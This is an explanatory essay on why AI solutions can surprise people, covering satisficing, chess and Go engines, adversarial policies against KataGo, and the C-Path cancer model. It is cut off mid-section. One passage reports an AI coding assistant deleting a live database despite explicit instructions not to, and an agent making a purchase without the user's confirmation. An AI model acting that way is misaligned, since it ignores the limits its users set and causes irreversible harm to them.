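# Why machine solutions can differ from what people expect, and whether that makes machines less predictable

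## The argument that machines reach solutions people would not expect

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes solve problems in ways that even their builders did not anticipate. Chess programs, for instance, beat the strongest human players, and some of their moves break basic principles of human strategy. Such unexpected solutions are part of what makes AI valuable, but they also make it harder to know in advance what a machine will do. This is a problem for a user deciding whether to rely on the machine, or a court deciding whether someone should have foreseen an accident.

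The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that machines escape the limits of human thinking and therefore reach solutions people do not expect. The article is mainly a proposal for regulation, in which a new agency would certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Scherer discusses surprising solutions for about four pages to show why courts may find harm caused by AI hard to deal with, but his premises are claims about psychology and computing rather than law.

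### The steps of the argument

Scherer reasons roughly as follows.

1. People cannot examine all the information they have in the time they have. They often settle for a solution that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.
2. A computer program can go through many more possibilities in the same time, including some that people never considered.
3. People also lean on preconceptions, conventional wisdom and rules of thumb (shortcuts that usually give a good answer and save examining every option). Programs have no inherent need of these, so they can reach solutions that people considered and rejected because something else appealed more to intuition.
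4. A program's solution can therefore depart a long way from the one that human thinking typically produces, and it may surprise even the program's designers.
5. The creativity that people see in such solutions is "something of an illusion". Computing power and freedom from human biases produce it.
6. Designers have a commercial reason to want systems that find unexpected solutions. They intend the capacity to surprise, though they do not intend each surprising act.

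The argument relies mainly on two examples, the chess programs and C-Path. C-Path is a program that found that the tissue around a breast tumour predicted the patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did.

The rest of the argument does not depend on the remark about illusion, which follows the statistician Nate Silver's verdict on a chess program. A move is just as hard to foresee if real creativity produced it, and Scherer himself says the examples matter to a lawyer because the actions were unexpected. He often uses the words "can" and "may", and he gives a reason why surprising solutions are possible but no estimate of how common they are. For many problems, the answer people settle for is also the best one, so a machine with a thousand times the computing power will return the answer they expected.

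Scherer adds a source of surprise unrelated to the limits of human thinking. Some systems keep learning after release, so their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter, which even the most careful designer cannot control or predict.

The argument comes with two concessions, one of which is in a footnote. Scherer observes that a program may find the best solution outright when there are few enough possibilities, as in Connect Four or checkers on the standard board. The footnote restricts this to problems that somebody can formalise and reduce to computer code. The restriction covers only the remark about optimal solutions, but the same limit seems to apply to the whole argument from wider search, because a program can compare possibilities only if they come in a form it can process and there is some way of scoring them.

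The other concession is that the surprises had so far been narrow, since a chess program only plays chess, however odd its moves. Scherer, who posted a first draft in May 2015, forecast that more versatile systems would make unforeseeable behaviour both more frequent and more serious. Such systems now exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose systems that summarise text, generate images and write computer code, and agents that use a web browser and other tools to pursue goals with much less human oversight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent bought something without the user's confirmation. These incidents fit Scherer's forecast but give much less support to the explanation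 behind it. Both were failures, not better solutions that people had overlooked out of habit, so freedom from rules of thumb does not explain them.

### Why people settle for good enough

Simon introduced the word satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), but the idea dates from *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The earlier paper criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action best satisfies them. Real people have nothing like this capacity. Simon replaced the calculation with a stopping rule, in which a person sets an acceptable level, goes through the options one at a time, and stops at the first that reaches it. Someone hunting for a flat this way decides on a maximum rent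 and a maximum journey to work, and takes the first flat that meets both. An optimiser would have to view every flat in the city and rank them all. The acceptable level can also change, rising after easy successes and falling after a run of failures.

In his 1956 article, Simon compared economists' models of choice with psychologists' models of learning. The economists assumed a far greater capacity for gathering information and computing with it, but in the few situations where anyone had compared the two, the learning theories seemed to describe actual behaviour better. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) reproduces an autobiographical passage in which Simon recalled that the article had shown that fairly simple mechanisms of choice let an organism survive in an uncertain environment, even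 when it has several needs that cannot be measured on a common scale.

Scherer takes from Simon the limits of the brain and the pressure of time but leaves out the environment, which is in the title of Simon's 1956 article. Simon's point was that surroundings have a structure that makes simple rules work, so a rule of thumb may be well suited to the place where people use it rather than a defect. Machines satisfice too, because any chooser that cannot examine every option needs a rule for when to stop. A chess program needs one because chess has far too many positions for any computer to go through. Connect Four and checkers, which computers have solved, are exceptions. In most problems of interest, then, people just stop searching earlier than machines do, which is a difference of degree, though possibly a very large one.

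*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, by the psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020), explains the difference in more detail. It attributes much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three limitations.

A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from in a lifetime. The Go program AlphaGo trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play, and the language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths calculates is equivalent to over 5,000 years of continuous speech.

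People also have limited computation, because each has one brain of fixed capacity. They cope by breaking problems into parts and setting subgoals. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve it from any starting position in at most 20 moves by using an enormous table of shortest paths. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate stages, such as finishing one whole side first.

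The third human limitation is communication. People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and institutions that accumulate knowledge across generations. Developers, however, can copy what one machine has learned directly into another.

Griffiths's point about subgoals adds to Scherer's argument. Go experts have called the play of some programs alien, and Griffiths attributes this impression to the absence of subgoals. On this account, the program chooses a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later, and it has no nearer aim that an onlooker could recognise. People are therefore surprised both because the machine reaches a different answer and because it does so without the subgoals they normally use to follow one another's reasoning.

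Griffiths also states the trade-off exactly, using a framework called rational metareasoning. A classically rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). A metareasoning agent first picks a computation *c*, and picks it so as to maximise

(expected utility of the best action, as estimated by *c*) − cost(*c*).

Suppose two agents value outcomes identically, but computation takes one of them a lot of time and effort and the other almost none. A much longer computation may be worthwhile for the second agent, and may lead it to choose a different action. Neither agent has made a mistake, given the time and effort that thinking takes each of them. This supports Scherer's conclusion but counts against some of the wording, which attributes the difference partly to human "cognitive biases". Griffiths grants that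 people's shortcuts cause errors, but also sees them as efficient, because they let people solve such a wide range of problems with so few resources.

The claim that machines are free of preconceptions also needs correcting. Machine learning calls a preconception an *inductive bias*, meaning anything other than the data that influences the conclusion a learner reaches. A learner with little data needs strong inductive biases that point the right way. A machine with a vast amount of data can manage with weaker ones and relies on them less, but it still has them.

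Griffiths's article is a theoretical essay and reports no experiment. Its prediction depends on whether a system shares the three shortages. Systems that do not may lack the traits that go with them. A space probe with little power and a slow radio link would face all three, so it might resemble human intelligence more closely.

### How machines look for solutions

*Search* means generating candidate solutions and comparing them by a score. A chess program, for example, generates sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. The *objective* is the score or reward that developers build or train a system to increase, such as the chance of winning in chess.

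A *neural network* is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little whenever the network makes an error, until the network performs well on the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that the features such a network uses to recognise a face or a sentence are discovered during training.

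*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by giving its outputs a score, called a reward, and making it more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim as learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over the long run. Nobody shows the system how to get the reward, so it can find methods that nobody had in mind.

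A *language model* is a neural network that developers first train to predict human text. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) writes as P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). To produce text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass a check for correctness.

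Scherer's description of a program sifting through more possibilities than a person could fits search algorithms best. A neural network does much of its sifting during training, which produces a mass of weights that even its developers cannot easily interpret. The description fits language models less well because they start from human writing, including its conventional wisdom. Language models also change how far the concession about formal problems applies, because a user can now describe a task in ordinary words without reducing it to code. Developers still needed a numerical score to train the system, so the formalising has moved from the task to the reward.

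### Three meanings of "predictable"

Scherer concludes that machine solutions may be unforeseeable, but it matters which part of them people cannot foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot tell at each junction whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but is confident before getting in that it will end up at the airport.

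*Action predictability* is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do, and for the visitor it is close to zero. *Outcome predictability* is how well the observer can say what result the system will bring about, and here it is high. A third property, *consistency*, is the extent to which the friend would take the same route if the visitor made the same trip next month, from the same house at the same hour. A friend who always takes the same route is perfectly consistent, but a passenger on the first trip still can't predict that route.

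Consistency is the easiest of the three to put a number on, because it requires only repetition. Rabanser and colleagues have an AI agent attempt the same task many times, find the share *p* of attempts that succeed, and score the task as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. They measure separately whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which corresponds to the friend's route. (They also use the word "predictability", but for something else again: whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success.)

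Scherer's argument directly concerns only action predictability. Its premises, that machines examine more options and depend less on human shortcuts, do not imply that a machine will behave differently on a second run or that its results will be hard to foresee. The Rubik's cube table returns the same moves each time it is given the same scrambled cube, and anyone can predict the outcome, a solved cube in 20 moves or fewer. Yet hardly anyone watching could name the next turn. Similarly, Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, observes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make at each turn but could predict that it would play to win.

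Even for actions, steps 1 to 3 show only that a machine's solution may differ from the one a person would have produced. Such a solution is unexpected to an observer who predicts by asking "what would I do?", but not necessarily to one who predicts in other ways. Someone who has studied a particular chess program for years, for example, may be able to predict its next move fairly well.

The larger gap in Scherer's argument is between actions and results. Courts deal with harm, which is a result. To get from surprising acts to unforeseeable harm, Scherer must also assume that unpredictable acts lead to unpredictable results, which is false in chess. Yudkowsky's example suggests when that assumption might hold. The visitor can be sure of reaching the airport only by knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the city. The corresponding facts about a chess program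 are easy to establish, since its objective is to win and its playing strength is on record. The owner of the deleted database had given the assistant an explicit prohibition, but even that did not make the outcome predictable.

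## Playing games without human rules of thumb

Suppose there are 1,000 options, in no particular order, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A satisficer takes the first one worth more than 0.9. On average, it examines about 10 options and gets one worth about 0.95. A machine that examines all 1,000 finds the best one, worth about 0.999. The machine does about 100 times the work for a result about 5% better. But the two make the same choice only about 1% of the time, because about 100 options are worth more than 0.9 and the satisficer is equally likely to find any of them first.

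With *n* options and an acceptance level of *t*, about *n*(1 − *t*) options are good enough, so the chance that both choosers pick the same one is roughly

1 / [*n*(1 − *t*)].

A satisficer with a stricter threshold of 0.99 examines about 100 options, averages 0.995, and agrees with the machine about 10% of the time. With a million options and the original threshold of 0.9, they agree about once in 100,000 cases, although the machine's result is still only about 5% better than the satisficer's. Extra computing power can therefore make a machine's choices less and less like a person's without making its results much better.

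However, a second satisficer who went through the same 1,000 options in a different random order would also agree with the first only about 1% of the time. People can often guess each other's choices because shared training and habits lead them to consider the same few options first, rather than search in a random order. In this example, a rule of thumb is an order for considering the options. A really good one would put the best option first, and the person would make the same choice as the machine after looking at only one option. How much machines and people differ in practice depends on how good the human ordering is, which has to be measured. Chess and Go are convenient for this because players record every move, and those moves can be compared with a strong program's choices in the same positions.

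### How a chess program searches

A chess program generates its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. These form a tree that soon becomes far too large to follow to the end of the game. The program therefore stops at some depth and applies a scoring function, a formula that gives a position a number by adding up things like the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best resulting score.

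A program can skip much of the tree without changing the score of its final choice. Suppose it has established that move A leaves it at least level, whatever the opponent does. It then turns to move B and loses its queen to the first reply it examines. It can drop B at once, since no other reply could make B better than A. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. It saves the most work when the program examines good moves first, so even an exhaustive search benefits from a rule of thumb about where to look. With good moves first, the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time as it could without pruning.

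IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, took this method further than any machine before it. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that it had 512 specialised chess chips and evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second. The journalist John Horgan interviewed its builders for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* in 1996, after Kasparov had won an earlier match. That year's machine searched every possible move up to 12 ply (a ply is one move by one player) and some lines further. Team member Murray Campbell said its moves were hard to explain because each came out of a search of something like 20 billion moves. The computer printed only the line of play it rated best.

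Deep Blue was not fully consistent either, so even an observer with a complete copy of it could have predicted its moves wrongly. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its predecessor, told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because many processors were searching in parallel.

Deep Blue was only partly free of human preconceptions. It did not rule out moves for looking ugly, but the function that scored the resulting positions was largely human doctrine in numerical form. IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on the machine's chess knowledge before the rematch. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a chess machine is "entirely free of prejudice and doctrine" because it just counts up values and analyses a few billion moves, which is about half right for Deep Blue. Scherer's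 claim that programs have no inherent need of rules of thumb describes how Deep Blue generated moves much better than how it scored them.

A program can do without a scoring function only when it can work out the true result of a position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), which proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions with ten pieces or fewer, for which a database already held the correct results. This meant they did not need to examine all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions in the game.

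Programmers have built similar databases for chess endings. They start with every checkmate position and work backward one move at a time, marking positions until none are left to mark. Databases now cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, so a computer can look up whether a player can force a win in that position and find a correct move. Some wins take hundreds of moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one of more than 200 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

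These endings fit Griffiths's point about subgoals. A human player wins an ending in stages, such as driving the king to the edge of the board, and an onlooker can name the stage. The shortest win need not pass through any stage that has a name. The result is certain, and anyone with the database can look up the moves, but the experts lack a reason they could have used to find the moves themselves.

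### How often engines and people choose the same move

Endgame wins of 200 moves are extreme cases, and we can learn little from them about ordinary positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often a chess engine (a program that plays chess) picks the move that a human player made. They took games from the website Lichess and sorted them by the players' rating, a number that rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. The average on Lichess was about 1525. They made nine test sets of roughly 500,000 positions each, for players rated from about 1100 to about 1900. They left out each player's first five moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

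The researchers tested three families of engine. Stockfish was a traditional search program whose scoring function used rules that human experts had developed. Leela combined search with a neural network that learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The researchers built the third, Maia, by training the same kind of network on human games to predict the human's move rather than find the best one.

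| Engine | Highest match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 ply | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 ply | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, medium strength | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

The strong engines chose a different move from the human more than half the time. That is far below the 99% in the example of the 1,000 options, because many chess positions have only one sensible move, such as recapturing a piece, and a person finds it as easily as a machine.

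Satisficing alone does not easily explain the Stockfish results. If people differed from engines only by stopping their search earlier, an engine made to stop early should play more like a person, especially a weak one. But Stockfish limited to a single ply still matched the 1900-rated players better than the 1100-rated ones, and the strongest version available was generally the best at predicting even fairly weak players. CSSLab (2020), a summary by the research group behind the study, describes weakened Stockfish as playing its regular chess with a lot of noise mixed in. People evidently consider different moves from engines and judge them differently, and limiting search depth reproduces neither difference.

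Maia did better without the search. It predicts the move that its network rates as most likely for a human, and adding a search made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each version was best at predicting players near the level it had trained on, so weak play has its own patterns and is not just good play with random errors. According to CSSLab, even when a player made a bad blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time.

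Some of the disagreement comes from people being hard to predict, not from the machine being strange. Nobody could score 100% on this test, because players at the same level have different styles and the same player may choose differently on meeting a position twice. Maia is perhaps the fairest yardstick, because it was built only to predict human moves. For 1900-rated players it reached 52.9%, only about 7 points more than the strongest Leela's 46.0%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report 57.1% for Maia-3 on a different set of fast games, where the original Maia models scored 51.6%, so even the newer version gets more than four moves in ten wrong. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on a human-guided search engine, calls Maia-3 the most accurate human move predictor at present and uses it to supply candidate moves.

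The engines also disagreed with each other. The strongest version of Leela and the deepest-searching version of Stockfish chose the same move only 47% of the time, hardly more often than that version of Leela matched 1900-rated humans, so there is no single machine move to compare with the human one. Two programs that can both examine moves a person would dismiss may still choose different moves, partly because they score positions differently and partly, no doubt, because many positions have several good moves.

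The study has limits as evidence for Scherer's argument. Its players were mostly amateurs in fairly quick games, and some of the disagreement is human error. Higher-rated players agreed with the strong engines more often, so grandmasters with two hours to think might agree more often still. The study also counts every different move equally, whether it was a dull alternative or one no expert had ever considered.

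### An error taken for depth

A surprising move may also be a mistake. In the best-known case, Deep Blue was losing the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov when, on its 44th move, it put a rook on a square where the rook did nothing to help. It lost the game almost immediately. Andrew Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* retells the statistician Nate Silver's account of what followed. Kasparov spent the evening trying to understand the move and, with the help of a chess computer, concluded that Deep Blue had been calculating so deeply that an apparent blunder made sense. Silver argued that this shook Kasparov's confidence for the rest of the match.

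The actual explanation was a bug. Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*, as quoted by participants in the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, says that the machine had selected a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game. The bug, which involved how the program managed its time, had also made a smaller version of Deep Blue give up a pawn for nothing in a training match. Hsu says a colleague fixed it that night, but Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* dates the repair to after the fourth game.

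Whether the move unsettled Kasparov is much less certain. The computer scientist Robert Hyatt called this part of the story idle speculation, and Kasparov won the game in which the move was played. After the match, Kasparov named the second game as the decisive one. In that game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material with its queen and made a quiet bishop move instead. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov believed only the top players in the world could find such a move, and that he suggested people might have been making moves for the machine.

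Some retellings seem to have merged the two moves. Klint Finley, writing in Wired, links the bug to a sacrifice that some accounts place late in game one and others early in game two. Finley then quotes a grandmaster praising a refined move of "defending while ahead". The grandmaster was almost certainly not describing the rook move, since Deep Blue was not ahead in the first game.

Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, lists the queen move as its choice until the search reached a depth setting of 11. The queen move's score then fell from 55 to 32, while the bishop move scored 37, so Deep Blue switched. Hyatt gave the position to Crafty, another chess program, running on old hardware, and it made the same switch within half a minute. Anyone with a similar machine could therefore have predicted fairly easily a move that the world champion thought was beyond any machine.

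Kasparov had misread Deep Blue twice. He mistook a malfunction for deep calculation, then suspected human help when the machine had calculated deeply. He knew as much about chess as anyone alive, but he could not tell from the strangeness of a move alone what had produced it. Deep Blue also erred near the end of the second game by allowing Kasparov a draw by endless checks, which lay slightly beyond the depth of its search. Kasparov did not see the draw either, and resigned.

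### AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

Shortly before the 1997 match, Dennis DeCoste expressed considerable doubt in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that Deep Blue's style of search would be enough to beat Kasparov. Deep Blue won. DeCoste also wrote that Go seemed certain to be too complex for the same approach, and he was more or less right. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player often has hundreds of legal moves, and, according to Nautilus, experts agree less about how to judge a position than they do in chess. The first programs to make progress scored a move by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

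AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks. DeepMind's researchers first trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the human's next move. They then improved it by self-play and trained another network to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. During a game, the move-predicting network steered the search towards plausible moves, but the search could still select a less plausible move if that move led to more wins.

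In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Convention calls for playing that kind of move closer to the edge, and professional commentators at first thought it might be a mistake. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

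This is unusually direct evidence for Scherer's third step. The same system held a model of human habit, which rated the move as something people would almost never play, and a search, which rated it best. The search won. The evidence also shows that AlphaGo was not free of human rules of thumb, since it had learned them from human games and used them to decide where to look first. What it had was a way to override them. (The figure is an estimate of what people do. It says nothing about how likely another strong program would have been to find the move.)

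In the fourth game, Lee played a similarly unlikely move against AlphaGo. On move 78 he placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's, and Metz reports that the program had put the chance of a person playing this move, too, at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the mistake came on move 79 but that the program's estimate of its chances did not reflect this until around move 87. AlphaGo probably made the mistake because its search concentrated on probable moves and had spent very little effort on this one. Its rule of thumb about what people play saved time in nearly every position but failed in this one, much as a human player's might.

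Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match, gives several reasons why professionals found AlphaGo hard to follow. One is the wider search that Scherer describes. Another is that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so its objective did not reward building the visible lead in territory that people associate with winning. Professionals who thought a game was balanced may have been looking at a position that AlphaGo had nearly won.

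Yudkowsky's remaining reason, which is absent from Scherer's argument, is that the professionals sometimes could not tell why a move was good even after seeing it, because they lacked the knowledge to work out its consequences. Yudkowsky compares this to giving people in the 11th century the plans for an air conditioner. With unlimited time to consider designs for cooling a house, they might come across this one, but they would reject it because they knew nothing about how pressure relates to heat.

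The essay also advises that an onlooker who thinks X is best and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that X was worse than it looked or Y better. Lee's win in the fourth game weakened this advice before the essay was posted on its current website. Yudkowsky added a note calling AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs", meaning that when its moves looked stupid, it was usually because people could not understand them, but occasionally because they were stupid. He thought the advice still applied to chess programs, which had been far better than human players for years.

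*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. It was given only the rules of Go, started from random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later stopped using some of them in favour of its own. It mastered ladders, long zigzag chases that end in a capture, only late in its training, although human beginners are taught them early on.

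The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played Go worse. The two networks differed mainly in their training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of human convention better than any match against a person could. Imitating people made the program easier to predict by human standards, but weaker. Still, self-play arrived at many of the same sequences that people had developed over centuries, so human convention was not all prejudice.

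AlphaGo Zero still used rules of thumb, but it learned them from its own games. Its network picked out a few promising moves without searching ahead, and its search then concentrated on those moves. These rules of thumb worked well in positions like the ones in the games it had learned from.

### What players have learned from the programs

An unexpected move can become normal once people have seen it often enough. Professional Go players now regularly invade a corner early in the game because strong programs do it, although teachers used to tell pupils to wait. Similarly, Kasparov wrote in 2010 that young chess players who trained with computers cared less about whether a move looked right and were becoming almost as free of dogma as the machines.

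In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the human's decision. Decision quality had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. The researchers also identified where each game first departed from every earlier game in their records. These new moves became more common after AlphaGo, and they were also better than new moves had been before.

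It is hard to say how much of this is understanding. A program rated the moves, so a player who memorised a program's openings would score well without knowing why they worked. Professionals everywhere also got strong Go programs at about the same time, so there is no comparable group who played without them. But the change was abrupt and came after decades of very little movement, so it is hard to believe the programs had no effect. For Scherer's argument, this means that some of what looked like a limit of the human mind was convention, which people dropped within a few years when they saw something better.

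Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people machine ideas more deliberately in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. The researchers looked in it for concepts, which they defined as directions in the large set of numbers that the network computes for each position. A position that scores higher along one of these directions has more of that concept. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that another network could improve by studying examples of them, and new, meaning that they were characteristic of AlphaZero's games and not already common in human ones.

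Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, although they had been given only the examples and no explanation in words. Some of AlphaZero's plans combined familiar ideas in ways that went against normal human priorities.

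The study had only four participants, and practice with this kind of puzzle may account for part of their gain. They were also among the best chess players in the world, so an ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same examples. Still, the result suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's unexpected moves follow patterns that people can learn, unlike the long wins in the endgame databases. Someone who has learned such a pattern can better predict the next move that follows it, though the study tested only whether the grandmasters could find good moves, not whether they could predict AlphaZero's.

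### Simple strategies that beat strong programs

By the early 2020s, Go programs were so much stronger than humans that professionals used them to check their own games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a way to beat KataGo, a freely available program that had learned mainly from self-play. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though weak human amateurs could beat the attacker.

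Its most effective method was to let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo kept playing elsewhere until the attacker captured the whole ring. A human player of modest ability would normally see the danger in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo-based program, without computer help during play.

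A plausible explanation is that rings of this kind rarely arise when strong programs play each other, so KataGo's network never learned to judge them properly. Over millions of games, it learned shortcuts for telling whether a group of stones is safe, but these failed on an unfamiliar shape. More search helped somewhat but did not remove the weakness, because the network guides which moves the search examines. Someone following Yudkowsky's advice would have assumed that there was a good reason for KataGo to ignore the ring.

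Programs with this weakness could beat any professional under normal conditions, and their results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal it. Anyone predicting a game between KataGo and an amateur exploiting it from playing strength alone would have been almost certain that KataGo would win, and would have been wrong. In chess and Go, predicting that a far stronger program will win is usually very reliable (later sections explain why), but it is less reliable when the opponent has searched for a position the program has never had to deal with.

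Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions containing the ring. They also ran many rounds of training a new attacker and then training the defender against it, and they tried replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

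## Finding patterns that people overlook or cannot see

KataGo's weakness probably lay in what its network had learned. Many AI systems do no search when in use and depend entirely on what they learned in training. A *classifier*, for example, assigns a label such as "cat" or "dog" to an input such as a photograph. Developers train it on labeled examples.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put into mathematical form what this kind of training favours. They define a feature as any number that a program can compute from the input, such as how furry an image looks. They rescale each feature *f* so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, write the label *y* as +1 or −1, and measure how useful the feature is by

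average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over all inputs *x*.

A feature's score is 0 if it is unrelated to the label and near 1 if it follows the label closely. The formula has no term for whether a person would notice the feature or think it relevant. If a faint texture tracks the label better than ear shape does, nothing in ordinary training favors ear shape.

The classifier can surprise people because it gives weight to evidence they had not considered, as does C-Path, Scherer's other main example. This differs from the wide search in Scherer's argument, which compares solutions that people rejected.

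### What C-Path measured

Pathologists estimate how aggressive a breast cancer is by examining slices of it under a microscope. Their grading system, which goes back to 1928, scores three features of the epithelium, the tissue that contains the cancer cells: whether the cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how many are dividing. The supporting tissue around them, called the stroma, does not affect the grade.

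*Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011) describes C-Path, which Beck, Sangoi and colleagues built to measure both tissues. They used images of tumour samples, each 0.6 mm across, from 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver.

1. The program divided each image into small patches of similar appearance and located the cell nuclei.
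2. The researchers labelled patches from 158 images by hand as epithelium or stroma and trained a classifier on them. It sorted new patches correctly 89% of the time.
3. The program computed 6,642 features for each image, including the texture of nuclei, the distances between different kinds of cell, and how the two tissues bordered each other.
4. The researchers fitted a model to the Dutch images that predicted whether a patient would be alive five years after surgery.

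The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With 6,642 features and only 248 patients, it can match the records perfectly by coincidence. The researchers therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' sizes, which pushes most weights to exactly zero.

The researchers tested the model first on Dutch patients whose records they had held back when fitting it, then on 286 of the Vancouver patients, a group with more older women and more advanced cancers. They left out 42 Vancouver patients whose images had helped to train the tissue classifier. In both groups, the patients C-Path rated high-risk died significantly sooner. When a pathologist graded the same small Dutch samples by the standard method, the grades were not significantly associated with survival, though pathologists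 normally see much more of the tumour.

Eleven features reliably influenced the prediction, eight from the epithelium and three from the stroma. A model using only the three stromal features separated the Vancouver patients about as well as the full model (P = 0.004, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000). A model using only the eight epithelial features separated them less well (P = 0.02).

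This comparison made C-Path famous, but both models predicted survival, and a smaller P value for one does not establish that it is better. Among the tumours that pathologists had graded as most abnormal, the epithelial model predicted survival very well (P = 0.002).

### Whether C-Path supports Scherer

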